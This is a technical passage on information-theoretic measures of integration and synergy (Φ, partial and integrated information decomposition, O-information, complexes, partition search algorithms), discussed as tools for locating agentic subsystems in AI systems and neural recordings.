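The swap's 2 bits are all transfer, one bit in each direction, with no synergy. The clones have 1 bit of redundancy that stays redundant. The last three systems have the same Φ of 1 bit for three different reasons, and the bottom one is the most awkward for anyone searching an AI system. In that system, neither unit's past predicts its own future or the other's. Only the relation between the units persists, so measuring each unit's memory and the flow between them would reveal nothing.

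The correction changes the conclusions of larger simulations. In the 2018 comparison of measures, whole-minus-sum Φ fell below zero as the noise in two linked nodes became more similar. Mediano and colleagues repeated this test, and the corrected version fell towards zero, as it should. They also simulated the whole human brain, varying the strength of the coupling between regions and averaging over all pairs. Near the coupling that best fits recordings from awake people, the original measure became sharply negative, while the corrected one had a clear positive peak.

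ΦID also accounts for some of the disagreement among measures of integration, because each of them responds to a different set of the sixteen amounts. The same is true of *transfer entropy*, the usual measure of directed influence between two time series. It is defined as $I(X_1;X_2'\mid X_2)$, and it equals

$$(U_1\to U_2) + (U_1\to R) + (S\to U_2) + (S\to R)$$

Only the first term is plain transfer. In recordings of 40 people watching a film, transfer entropy from breathing to heart rate was higher than in the reverse direction. Mediano and colleagues traced the difference mainly to synergy between the pasts of the two signals, and found no significant difference in plain transfer. Someone who measured transfer entropy between two AI agents could likewise mistake synergy between their pasts for information passed from one to the other.

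However, ΦID gives 1 bit of transfer both for the late copier in the earlier comparison and for a unit that really copies its neighbour, because the two have the same joint distribution. Mediano and colleagues state that amounts computed from observational data describe prediction. The word "causation" in the names of two modes is justified only if the distribution comes from interventions and some further conditions hold.

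### A cheaper balance

With more than two sources the number of amounts grows extremely fast, so many researchers compute only a summary. The *O-information* of $n$ variables is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{i=1}^n \big[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\big]$$

where $X_{-i}$ means all the variables except $X_i$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates and a negative value that synergy does. Two coins and their XOR have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and any two of the three variables also have 2 bits, so $\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1$. Three records of one toss give $\Omega = 1 + 3(1-1) = 1$. For three variables Ω is the difference $R - S$ from above, with any one of them as the target.

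O-information needs only $2n+1$ entropies and no redundancy function. It also has no target, so nobody has to decide in advance which variable the others are informative about. However, it doesn't give separate amounts for redundancy and synergy. If the XOR triple and the three identical records are combined into one system, with the two groups independent of each other, Ω for all six variables is exactly 0, the same as for six independent coins. Riedl and Rosas describe O-information as a net balance and recommend it as one way to avoid computing a full decomposition. It is always zero for two variables, so it can't distinguish synergy from redundancy in a single pair of units.

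### The two-bit copy

The most damaging example for PID in practice is the system in the table with two independent units that each keep their own value. With the units' pasts as sources and their joint future as the target, each past gives 1 bit about the joint future, and the two together give 2. MMI therefore sets the redundancy to $\min(1,1) = 1$ bit, which leaves no unique information for either unit and a synergy of $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. MMI thus assigns both redundancy and synergy to units that never interact. It gives the same values for the swap, whose joint future is the same two bits in the other order.

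This is the *two-bit copy* problem, which Malte Harder and colleagues first raised against Williams and Beer's original redundancy function, $I_{\min}$. Both functions test whether two sources give the same *amount* of information, but redundancy requires them to give the same information.

Using MMI to calculate all sixteen ΦID amounts introduces more errors. For the two value-keeping units, it correctly gives each unit 1 bit of storage, but it also adds 2 bits of $S\to S$, 1 bit each of $R\to S$ and $S\to R$, and −1 bit for each of the four amounts that link synergy with a single unit. These spurious amounts sum to zero. The corrected Φ is therefore still 0, and so is the difference $R - S$, which does not depend on the redundancy function. But someone who looked only at synergistic storage ($S\to S$) would conclude that the two units jointly hold 2 bits that neither holds alone.

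MMI has a respectable justification, since several rival redundancy functions agree with it when the variables are Gaussian. Liardi and colleagues point out that this agreement was shown for two sources and a *single* target variable. A joint future consists of at least two variables. Yet one of the emergence tests that Riedl and Rosas describe uses MMI with two agents' joint future as the target, and researchers have already applied this test to groups of language models. The test should be expected to give some positive synergy even for two agents that each keep repeating themselves.

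### Repairs that conflict

Harder and colleagues proposed the *identity property*, which requires the redundancy between two sources to equal their mutual information when the target is the pair of sources itself. A weaker version, *independent identity*, requires only that independent sources have zero redundancy for that target. Of the 19 functions that Liardi and colleagues compare, 13 satisfy the weaker version.

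The best known of the 13 is BROJA, named after its authors' initials. It keeps each source's relationship with the target fixed, varies the relationship between the sources, and finds the least information the sources could jointly give about the target. Any information the real system gives beyond that minimum is synergy. In the XOR case, each coin is independent of the target, so the minimum is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. In the two-bit copy, the target determines both sources, so nothing can vary. The minimum is therefore the actual 2 bits, and BROJA correctly assigns 0 bits to synergy and 1 bit of unique information to each unit. BROJA's main limitation is that it gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

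Matthias and colleagues prove that no function can satisfy independent identity for every number of sources if it must also meet two other conditions: no amount is ever negative, and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. Their counterexample has three sources, two coins and their XOR, and the target is all three together. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, but the target holds only 2 bits in total, so at least two of the sources must overlap. However, any two of the sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of those two. Independent identity then implies that no pair overlaps.

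Their second result applies even with two sources and does not involve the identity property. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, under which the information about a pair of variables is the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first. Matthias and colleagues show that redundancy cannot also obey this rule if the amounts are non-negative and relabelling makes no difference. In their example, the sources are again two coins, and the target consists of coin 1 and the XOR.

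- *Coin 1 first.* Coin 2 gives no information about coin 1, so the redundancy is 0. Once coin 1 is known, it has nothing more to give about the XOR, so the redundancy is again 0. The total is 0 bits.
- *XOR first.* Neither coin alone gives any information about the XOR, so the redundancy is 0. Once the XOR is known, either coin determines coin 1, so the redundancy is 1. The total is 1 bit.

The target is the same in both cases, and only the order of its components differs. For a system over time, redundancy about the joint future is therefore generally not the sum of redundancy about one unit's future and redundancy about the next unit's future. Liardi and colleagues warn that the results of analyzing the components one by one will depend on the order used.

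So at least one of these conditions has to be relaxed, and researchers disagree about which. Matthias and colleagues are least willing to give up invariance under relabelling. A weather forecast, for example, is no more or less uncertain when someone converts it from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Liardi and colleagues are more willing to relax it. If the components of the target really are separate things, a target made of coin 1 and coin 2 may differ in a relevant way from one with four arbitrary labels.

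Others reject the identity property itself. Suppose two observers each see one coin, and both coins land tails. Each observer knows that at least one coin landed tails. This shared knowledge rules out one of four outcomes, which is worth $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits about the pair. The *shared exclusions* function defines redundancy this way, so it assigns some redundancy to the two-bit copy, though for a better reason than MMI does. The drawback is that redundancy can be negative. If the target is the XOR, the same shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues accept this as a coherent notion of misinformation but put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a function that needs it.

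The case for independent identity seems strong in the search for agentic subsystems, because the components of a joint future belong to identifiable units, and a method that finds synergy between unconnected units is of little use for drawing a boundary. Liardi and colleagues give similar advice for systems that evolve in time, and for noisy data they also recommend functions that change smoothly with the probabilities. BROJA meets both conditions. With only two sources, it is also non-negative and unaffected by relabelling, so a study that compares units in pairs can avoid the first conflict.

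### Integration rebuilt from synergy

Griffith proposes replacing IIT's integration measure with synergy. He divides the past and the future into parts and leaves the present state whole, instead of cutting connections. He treats the parts of the past as sources and calculates the information about the present state that they provide only together. He then repeats the calculation with the parts of the future, and integration is the smaller of the two scores. He also suggests three variants that treat past and future together.

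Most of Griffith's comparisons use only the past side, with synergy calculated as in BROJA. The swap's score drops from 2 bits to 0 because each unit has only one input, while two units that each compute the XOR of both values keep their score of 1. One result in his table is harder to defend. If one unit computes the XOR and the other resets to zero, the synergy is 1 bit, but if the other unit keeps its value, the synergy is 0, even though the first unit does the same thing in both systems. In the second system, the XOR and the kept value together determine both past values, so the present state is a relabelled two-bit copy. The zero follows from combining independent identity with invariance under relabelling. As a result, a unit that combines two inputs can add nothing to the score because of what its neighbour stores.

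When Griffith applied the complete measure, which includes both the past and the future side, every example system scored zero, so he used only the past side for the comparison. The minimisation needed to calculate the synergy is also still a research problem for more than three parts. The proposal therefore does not yet provide a measure that could replace Φ.

### Synergy as a test for emergence

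Riedl and Rosas propose a broader use for PID, as the shared criterion that claims of emergence in AI lack. Under their condition, a system's behaviour is emergent *only if* the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. This makes claims of emergence falsifiable. It also avoids the known problem that some "emergent abilities", which appear suddenly as language models grow, depend on how the benchmark is scored.

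Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy can sometimes be identified without a full decomposition, by showing that the other three amounts are too small to explain a result. Their example is a study in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI model. On questions that the model could not solve by itself, its own answers carry almost no information about success, so its unique information and the redundancy must both be close to zero. People still did better on these questions with the model than without it. Riedl and Rosas conclude that this gain is synergy, because a person's ability to work with the model was statistically distinct from their ability to work alone.

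One objection is that the model may simply have prompted people to recall what they already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this counts as synergy by definition, since the knowledge did not appear in the solo answers. That is consistent, but the classification depends heavily on what one takes the source to be. If the source were everything the person knows, the same information would be unique to the person.

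Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not dictate the parts, the target, the time lag or the redundancy function. Because no redundancy function has every desirable property, they argue that researchers should choose one that suits the application and check whether the result holds under others. This is a reasonable response to the impossibility results, provided that the alternatives do not share the relevant errors. They cite a multi-agent study that checked its findings with both MMI and $I_{\min}$. Both functions give the wrong answer for the two-bit copy, so their agreement cannot rule out that error.

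Mediano and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between MMI and *common change in surprisal*, which does satisfy independent identity. Across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, society and simulations, the versions of corrected Φ computed with the two functions had a rank correlation of 0.95. However, corrected Φ depends on the redundancy function only through $R\to R$, and MMI gives the correct value for that amount in the two-bit copy. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the separate synergy amounts agree.

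## From a score to a boundary

Φ and related measures score a set of variables that someone has already chosen. A Φ of 1 bit for units 3 and 8 of a network shows that those two units depend on each other, but not whether they are a complete subsystem, part of a larger one, or members of two different subsystems that interact.

Cutting through a good candidate subsystem should destroy a lot of information, while cutting it off from its surroundings should destroy little. Berg and colleagues use the same graph for both tests. Its nodes are agents, and the weight of each link is the mutual information between two agents' hidden states. The group is integrated as a whole if even the weakest cut crosses a large share of the total weight. A cut that crosses very little weight is a plausible boundary between two coalitions.

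Total correlation cannot choose the set, because it never falls when variables are added. If a variable $Y$ joins a set $X$, total correlation changes by

$$TC(X,Y) - TC(X) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = I(X;Y)$$

which is never negative. In the earlier coin example, Ann's and Ben's notes have a total correlation of 1 bit, and adding Cem's and Dora's raises it to 2. The whole system therefore always scores at least as high as any part of it.

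The weakest cut has the opposite problem. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011) points out that a large network plus one disconnected unit always has a Φ of zero, because the weakest cut only separates that unit from the network. The score of the whole therefore doesn't reveal the network inside it, so a search has to compare subsets.

### Complexes and exclusion

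Tononi defined a complex as a subset that is not contained in a larger subset with a higher Φ. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (Mayama, Akita and colleagues, 2025) calls a complex a *main complex* if none of its own subsets has a higher Φ.

Suppose two agents each have three units, and every link inside an agent has a weight of 4. The weight of a cut is the total weight of the links it crosses, and a set's score is the weight of its lightest cut. In one version of the system, each unit has a single link of weight 1 to a counterpart in the other agent. In the other version, each unit has a link of weight 3 to every unit in the other agent.

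| Set | Score with weak links between agents | Score with strong links between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent alone | 8 | 8 |
| Both agents together | 3 | 17 |

With weak links between two agents, each agent is a main complex, and the two together form a complex that is not a main one. With strong links, the combined system is the only complex, even though nothing inside either agent has changed.

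Complexes can thus be nested. Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, apply the same rule to directed networks. They add up the weights crossing a cut in each direction and take the smaller total, which is zero if all the connections across the cut run in the same direction. In their ten-node illustration, a tight core of four nodes lies inside a looser core of five.

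Integrated information theory does not allow this kind of overlap. The software described in *PyPhi* (2017) finds the subset with the highest Φ, excludes every subset that overlaps it, and looks for further complexes only among what remains. This rule is stricter than Tononi's original version, in which one element could belong to several complexes. In a six-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, the whole scores 0.15 and a subset of four units scores 0.27, so the whole does not count as a complex, even though they say that from outside it "undoubtedly behaves as a highly integrated whole".

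Exclusion rules out finding agents nested within agents. In the example above, it removes the team when the links between the agents are weak and the individual agents when the links are strong. But a company staffed by AI agents could pursue one goal while each of its members pursues another, and a search for agentic subsystems should be able to report both the company and its members. Albantakis and colleagues justify exclusion by the definite nature of experience, which has no obvious counterpart in agency. It seems better to drop exclusion and keep all the complexes.

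### Recursive splitting

Scoring every subset is feasible only for small systems. A faster method cuts the whole system at its weakest point, then cuts each piece at its own weakest point, and continues until only single units remain. Mayama and colleagues used it on graphs of up to about 900 electrodes.

This method cannot miss a complex, provided that adding variables to either side of a cut never makes the cut weaker. If the weakest cut of a large set passed through a complex inside it, the part of the cut within the complex would be no stronger than the whole cut, so the complex would be at least as easy to divide as the larger set. But a complex is by definition harder to divide than any larger set that contains it. Each complex therefore stays whole until it is itself the set being cut. It also follows that any two complexes are either nested or share no variables.

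Sums of link weights and the mutual information between the two sides both satisfy the condition, but whole-minus-sum Φ does not. If two units swap values, Φ across the cut between them is 2 bits. Adding a pair of locked clones, one on each side of the cut, lowers Φ to 1 bit.

To avoid splitting off single agents, Berg and colleagues minimise the *normalised cut* instead:

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

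Here $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links crossing the boundary, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the link weights of every agent in $A$. The correction favours balanced groups, but it also loses the guarantee. Take ten units in a chain, joined by links of weight 2, with an eleventh attached to one end by a link of weight 1. The ordinary cut removes the eleventh unit and leaves the other ten as a complex. The normalised cut is 1.03 for that split but 0.21 for splitting the ten down the middle, so minimising it divides the ten instead. Whether a long, loose chain should count as one subsystem is debatable, and choosing a cut decides the question before any data are examined.

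Recursive splitting also needs a stopping rule, because it will divide even a uniform group. Berg and colleagues compute the ratio of the average mutual information within the two pieces to the average across the boundary. They suggest stopping when this ratio falls below a threshold, when a piece is too small to interpret, or when the split changes between random seeds or time windows. The threshold partly determines how many coalitions the method finds. Each split also assigns every agent to one of the two groups, even an agent with no real ties to either.

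### Patterns that move between variables

A complex is a set of variables, but an agent may move from one set to another. The usual example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The glider is a small pattern that occupies different cells as it travels across the grid. One could list different cells for each time step, but the list would be the same for every run, and in another run the glider may start elsewhere or never appear.

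For this reason Martin Biehl, working with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, proposed looking for *patterns*: particular variables that take particular values at particular times. Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, scores a pattern $x$ by its *complete local integration*:

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi}\ \log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}$$

The minimum is over all partitions $\pi$ of the pattern into two or more parts $x_b$. A positive value means that, however one divides the pattern, its parts occur together more often than if they were independent. Biehl's intuition is that we rarely see an arm without the rest of a body. Soap bubbles also pass this test, as he acknowledges, so an integrated pattern is only a candidate for being an agent.

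The smallest example in the thesis has two units that never interact. A fair coin toss sets each unit to 0 or 1, and each then keeps its value for three time steps.

| Pattern and cut | Probability of the pattern | Product over the parts | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 is 0 at steps 1 and 2, cut between the steps | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| Unit 1 is 0 at all three steps, cut into two parts | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
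| Unit 1 is 0 at all three steps, cut into three parts | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 bits |
| Both units are 0 at step 1, cut between the units | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 bits |

The three-step pattern scores 1 bit, the smaller of its two values. The pattern that spans both units scores 0, which is correct because neither unit affects the other. Any one history of this system contains exactly eight integrated patterns, four for each unit: the full three-step record and the three pairs of time steps.

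The *disintegration theorem* shows how to find all of these patterns at once. For one complete history, here six values, we calculate the log ratio of each of its 203 partitions, including the trivial one that leaves it whole. We keep a partition only if no finer one has an equal or lower ratio. By the theorem, every part of a kept partition is either a single variable or an integrated pattern, and every integrated pattern in the history is a part of some kept partition.

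Every part of a kept partition must be integrated, because otherwise splitting that part would give a finer partition with an equal or lower ratio, and the original would not have been kept. Conversely, every integrated pattern is a part of some kept partition, namely the one that cuts everything else into single variables. Any finer partition would have to split the pattern, which raises the ratio. In the two-unit example, leaving the history whole and separating the two units both give a ratio of 0. The second partition is finer, so it is kept, and its parts are the two three-step records. At a ratio of 1 bit, six more partitions are kept, each containing one of the six pairs.

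Biehl then adds noise. At each step the two units keep their joint state with probability 0.97, and otherwise they jump to one of the other three states. In a history without jumps, the original eight patterns score more than ten times higher than any others. But weakly integrated patterns that span both units now appear, and one of them moves from one unit to the other. In principle, the method could follow a plan that passes from one AI agent to another, which an analysis based on a fixed list of agents would miss.

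So far this is a demonstration on six binary variables, and the patterns are odd. Some skip the middle time step. Others overlap, since a unit's first two steps form one entity and all three steps form another. Two entities can therefore share a past, and Biehl's definition then no longer uniquely determines what an entity perceives.

### Markov blankets and individuality

Two other approaches define a boundary by what crosses it. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once the blanket is known, neither side gives any further information about the other:

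$$I(\text{inside};\text{outside}\mid\text{blanket}) = 0$$

For a robot, the blanket might consist of its sensors and motors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2013 that living organisms have such blankets. Biehl describes Friston's simulation of 128 moving particles, in which two particles count as linked if they have recently come close. Friston ranks the particles by how strongly they belong to the most interconnected cluster, takes the top eight as the inside, and builds the blanket around them.

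Biehl objects that the number eight is arbitrary, that the method always finds exactly one entity, and that the inside could switch to a different group of particles and still count as the same entity. A more general problem is that the clustering step picks out the entity in this simulation, and conditional independence only supplies its boundary. Conditional independence could not pick out the entity by itself, because it doesn't constrain the inside. For example, two robots that never interact are not one agent, yet they have a joint blanket made up of both robots' sensors and motors.

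Krakauer and colleagues' information theory of individuality looks at prediction over time instead. Their measure of how much the environment $E_n$ adds to the system's own state $S_n$ is the last term in the chain rule:

$$I(S_n,E_n;S_{n+1}) = I(S_n;S_{n+1}) + I(E_n;S_{n+1}\mid S_n)$$

The first term on the right is the information the system carries into its own future. In a good individual, this term is large compared with the environment's contribution, though for an agent that contribution should not be zero.

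This test does not require the inside to be unified either. Two independent units that keep their own values carry 2 bits into the future, none of them from the environment, so the pair counts as a perfect individual even though its Φ is 0. Φ, in turn, ignores how much the environment contributes, so a search for agents needs both kinds of test. Biehl notes that Krakauer and colleagues' approach is also limited because the variables that make up an individual can change over time but must be the same in every run.

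### The choice of variables, grain and timescale

The choice of variables and time lag affects both Φ and the boundary that any of these methods finds. For the two units that swap values, whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 bits at a lag of one step. At a lag of two steps, each unit has its own value back, and Φ is 0. Someone who recorded only every second step would conclude that the units never interact.

Changing the variables can also remove a boundary, even if no information is lost. In the earlier example, two units get new random values at each step, except that a matching pair stays matching and a differing pair stays differing. The pair has a Φ of 1 bit. The same system can also be described by whether the units match and the value of unit 1. Each description determines the other. In the new description, the first variable never changes, the second gets a new random value at each step, and neither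 affects the other, so Φ is 0. A neural network can likewise be described by its individual units or by combinations of them, and a part that is integrated in one description may not be integrated in the other.

One response is to try several grains and keep the one with the highest score. Mayama and colleagues did this for time, averaging neural activity over windows of seven widths, from 1 to 64 milliseconds, and using the highest-scoring width for each session. They warn that picking the maximum may favour overestimates, so they also analysed each width separately and again found that integrated information rose and then fell over the course of learning. This makes the trend more credible, but it does not establish that the same electrodes formed the main complex at every width.

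Merging variables into coarser ones can hide an agent's boundary. Biehl discusses a method by Erik Hoel and colleagues that can combine variables from different places and times into a single macro variable. Once two variables have been merged, no boundary can separate them in any run, even if an agent occupies only one of them.

The result also depends on how the measure treats variables outside the candidate. Balduzzi and Tononi average over all possible outside inputs, whereas *PyPhi* fixes the outside variables in their current state. Suppose two units swap values only while a third unit, a switch, is on. Under the fixed-state rule, the pair is integrated only while the switch is on, whereas averaging mixes the on and off cases. A boundary in an AI system could therefore appear or vanish from moment to moment under the fixed-state rule, even if the system's connections don't change.

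## The cost of searching partitions and estimating information

Recursive splitting finds complexes quickly if we can find the weakest cut of each piece and measure how much information it destroys. Both steps can require a lot of computation or data, because the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of variables, some measures require a long calculation for every cut, and estimating the information can take more data than any recording contains. Good shortcuts exist for the search, but they do little to reduce the data needed, and in practice most of them use only pairwise relationships between variables.

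### The number of cuts and terms

A set of $n$ variables has $2^{n-1}-1$ bipartitions, because each variable can go on either of two sides, swapping the sides changes nothing, and one of the remaining assignments leaves a side empty. A search for complexes also has to consider subsets, so each variable can go on one side, on the other, or outside the candidate, which gives $3^n$ assignments. Removing those with an empty side, and again ignoring swaps, leaves $(3^n-2^{n+1}+1)/2$ cuts to test.

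| Variables | Bipartitions | Partitions into any number of parts | Bipartitions of every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 511 | 115,975 | 28,501 |
| 12 | 2,047 | 4,213,597 | 261,625 |
| 20 | 524,287 | about 52 trillion | about 1.7 billion |
| 100 | about $6\times10^{29}$ | about $5\times10^{115}$ | about $3\times10^{47}$ |

Most studies therefore consider only bipartitions. Kitazono and colleagues point out that this restriction is harmless if the loss is not normalised, because cutting a system into more parts then only destroys more information.

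The number of terms in a partial information decomposition grows even faster. Each term corresponds to a collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. With three sources, for example, one term is the information that source 1 gives alone and that sources 2 and 3 give only together. Two sources have 4 terms, three have 18, four have 166 and five have 7,579. Integrated information decomposition pairs every term for the past with every term for the future, so it has 16 terms for two units and 324 for three.

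Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Besides summaries such as O-information, they list three alternatives: calculating only the terms of interest, using a reduced decomposition whose size grows linearly with the number of sources, or decomposing every small subset and aggregating the results. A hundred variables have 161,700 triplets, which is manageable, but analysing triplets misses synergy that needs four variables at once.

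### Exact causal Φ

Causal Φ takes much more computation per cut, because calculating it requires further searches. *PyPhi* sets out the steps for IIT 3.0. Starting from the transition table, the software goes through every mechanism, every set of units whose past or future the mechanism might constrain, and every way of dividing the mechanism and that set between two parts. Each division requires comparing two probability distributions, which comes to about 3.5 billion comparisons for ten units. The software has to repeat this process for every cut of every subset that might be a complex.

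*PyPhi* can skip many comparisons if the user specifies which connections are missing, but its practical limit is still about 10 to 12 binary units. This figure comes from the original description of the software, and there seems to be no newer official one. According to the project page, the current release still implements IIT 3.0, while the code for IIT 4.0 is a development version. That version can also calculate upper bounds on Φ without the full search. An upper bound near zero could rule out a candidate, but a high one would not show that the candidate is integrated.

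Mathematical analysis can replace the search for very regular systems, but trained neural networks lack the regularity this requires. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings in which each unit computes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. He proves that every such ring with at least eight units is a complex under IIT 4.0, as long as the number of units is not a multiple of three. The proof covers rings far too large for the software to analyse. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* uses a similar shortcut for infinitely large networks with uniform connections, where the weakest cut always isolates a single unit.

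*Integrated information theory* (2026) states that nobody has computed or approximated Φ for any real physical system, and that researchers have so far computed only proxies. An approximation comes with some reason to think it is close to the true value, whereas a proxy is a different quantity that one hopes will behave similarly. The faster methods below all search for the weakest cut of an observational measure, so we could not draw definite conclusions about causal Φ even from a perfect search.

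### Queyranne's algorithm

For one observational measure, the mutual information between the two sides of a cut, there is a fast search that always finds the weakest cut. It depends on a property called submodularity. A function $f$ of sets is submodular if adding a variable to a set never raises $f$ by less than adding the same variable to a larger set that contains the first:

$$f(S\cup\{u\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{u\})-f(T)\quad\text{for } S\subseteq T,\ u\notin T$$

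Let $f(S)$ be the mutual information between $S$ and all the other variables. Moving $u$ into $S$ changes $f$ by $H(u\mid S)-H(u\mid R)$, where $R$ is the set of variables that remain outside. Conditioning on more variables never increases entropy, so as $S$ grows and $R$ shrinks, the first term cannot rise and the second cannot fall. The change therefore never increases, as the definition requires.

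Maurice Queyranne's algorithm uses this property as follows:

1. Start with any unit and add the others one at a time, always choosing the unit $u$ with the smallest $f(W\cup\{u\})-f(\{u\})$, where $W$ is the set so far. Roughly speaking, this is the unit with the strongest ties to $W$.
2. Record the cut that separates the last unit added from all the others. Submodularity guarantees that no other cut between the last two units is cheaper.
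3. Merge the last two units into one and start again, until only one unit is left.

The weakest recorded cut is the weakest cut of the whole system. If the system's weakest cut separates the last two units of some round, the cut recorded in that round is equally weak. Otherwise, merging the two units leaves the weakest cut available for the next round.

For 20 units, the algorithm evaluates $f$ 2,679 times, compared with 524,287 for an exhaustive search. Recursive splitting must find 19 weakest cuts to separate all 20 units, so finding every complex takes at most about 51,000 evaluations instead of 1.7 billion.

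Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, proved that the algorithm applies to mutual information and timed it on Gaussian data. It took one second with 40 variables, while they estimate that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. With 1,000 variables it took 9,738 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. They also tested it on a chain of 30 nonlinear oscillators with an adjustable link between the 20th and the 21st. The weaker they made the link, the more often the algorithm split the chain there.

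Stochastic interaction and geometric Φ are not submodular, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the weakest cut for either measure. Kitazono and colleagues tested it on both. Its running time grew as about $N^{3.07}$ for stochastic interaction and $N^{4.78}$ for geometric Φ, where $N$ is the number of units. They also compared its answers with those of an exhaustive search on simulated networks of 14 units, using 100 networks for each setting. The algorithm found the weakest cut every time for stochastic interaction. For geometric Φ, it found the weakest cut every time in randomly connected networks and 97% of the time in networks made of two unconnected halves.

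The 3% of cases in which the algorithm missed the weakest cut matter more here than they did in that study. In those cases it returned the second- or third-weakest cut, so its estimate of Φ was nearly right, and the error is negligible for measuring the amount of integration. But it cut off a single unit where the weakest cut separated the two halves, so it failed completely to find the boundary between two subsystems.

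Normalisation causes a more serious problem. The usual correction for uneven cuts is to divide the loss by the entropy of the smaller part, but Kitazono and colleagues note that this destroys submodularity even for mutual information. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, tried the algorithm on normalised geometric Φ in 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 nodes, and it found the weakest cut in three of them.

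### Spectral clustering

Toker and Sommer's own method represents the system as a graph. Each unit is a node, and the weight $w_{ij}$ of the link between two units measures how strongly they depend on each other. The method then searches for the split with the smallest normalised cut. Finding this split exactly is also intractable for large graphs, but a good approximation exists.

Let $W$ be the table of link weights and $D$ the diagonal table whose entries are each unit's total link weight. The *Laplacian* of the graph is $L=D-W$. If each unit $i$ receives a number $y_i$, then

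$$y^{\top}Ly=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly linked units have similar numbers. If the numbers could take only two values, one for each side of a split, the sum would be proportional to the weight of the links that cross the split. Allowing any real numbers turns the problem into an equation that computers solve quickly:

$$Ly=\lambda Dy$$

The solution with the smallest $\lambda$, which is 0, assigns every unit the same number, so it cannot be used to split them. The solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$ is the normalised *Fiedler vector*. The sign of each unit's entry in this vector determines which of the two groups it belongs to.

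In a chain of four units with link weights 4, 1 and 4, the second-smallest $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the Fiedler vector is $(1,\ 0.8,\ -0.8,\ -1)$. The sign changes at the weak middle link, which is the right place to cut. The entries for the two middle units are slightly closer to zero because each has a link across the boundary. The normalised cut there is $1/9+1/9\approx0.22$. No split can have a normalised cut below $\lambda$, so a large $\lambda$ means that no good split exists.

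For each dataset, Toker and Sommer transformed the correlations between units in various ways, removed links below various thresholds, and used spectral clustering to generate 2,189 candidate splits. They calculated normalised geometric Φ across each split and kept the lowest value. The method is fast because the number of candidates does not grow with the size of the network.

This method found the same split as an exhaustive search in 95 of the 100 small simulated networks. It did so less often on real recordings from sets of 14 electrodes in the brains of two monkeys, with a match in 46 of 112 sets for one monkey and 67 of 112 for the other. Its values of Φ were still always close to the exact ones on average.

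Toker and Sommer also simulated larger networks that they had cut into two unconnected halves, so the correct split was known. With 50 nodes, the method found a split very similar to the correct one in 37 of 40 networks. With 300 nodes, it did so in only 10 of 40, but the normalised Φ across its splits still differed from the value across the true cut by less than 0.001 bits on average. Toker and Sommer suggest that these networks have several splits that lose almost no information. Similarly, for a full set of electrodes from one monkey, a Monte Carlo search that ran for ten days found two splits with very slightly lower Φ than the spectral one, and all three splits were quite different from one another.

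A search can thus estimate Φ well and still leave the boundary undetermined. Researchers who use such a method to find agents should report the best-scoring split and any others that score nearly as well. Berg and colleagues use the same spectral step to split their graph of AI agents.

### Complexes among 900 electrodes

The largest extraction of complexes from living tissue also uses a graph of pairs. Mayama and colleagues grew neurons from the cortex of rat embryos on chips that can record from up to 1,024 electrodes at once. They stimulated the neurons with electrical pulses at 32 electrodes, in patterns determined by two hidden binary sources, and the neurons gradually began to respond differently to the two sources. They ran 27 experiments on 12 cultures. Each experiment had 100 sessions of 256 trials.

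For each session, they built a graph of the electrodes that responded more to one source than to the other. They weighted the link between each pair of electrodes by the pair's corrected Φ, calculated from whether each electrode was more or less active than usual in successive time windows. Some graphs had about 900 electrodes, and a graph of 900 has 404,550 links. They extracted the main complexes by recursive splitting, then divided each result by the number of links in the graph, because a cut through a larger graph crosses more links and would otherwise score higher for that reason alone.

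Integration followed how much the network updated its estimate of the hidden sources more closely than how accurately it inferred them. The average rank correlation across experiments was 0.89 with the amount of updating and 0.38 with accuracy, and the correlation with accuracy was negative in 7 of the 27 experiments.

The study shows that the search itself is feasible at this scale. However, the score of a complex is a sum over pairs of electrodes, which can differ completely from the Φ of the 900 electrodes as a single system.

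### What pairs can miss

In the earlier example of two separate coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent. Every link in the graph therefore has a weight of 0, yet every cut of the set destroys 1 bit. A pairwise method would break up this set, even though three binary variables with independent pairs can't be more tightly bound.

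Larger groups make this worse. If $n-1$ variables are independent coin tosses and the last one records whether the number of heads is odd, then any $n-1$ of the variables are independent. With $n=4$, even a search through all triplets would find no dependence.

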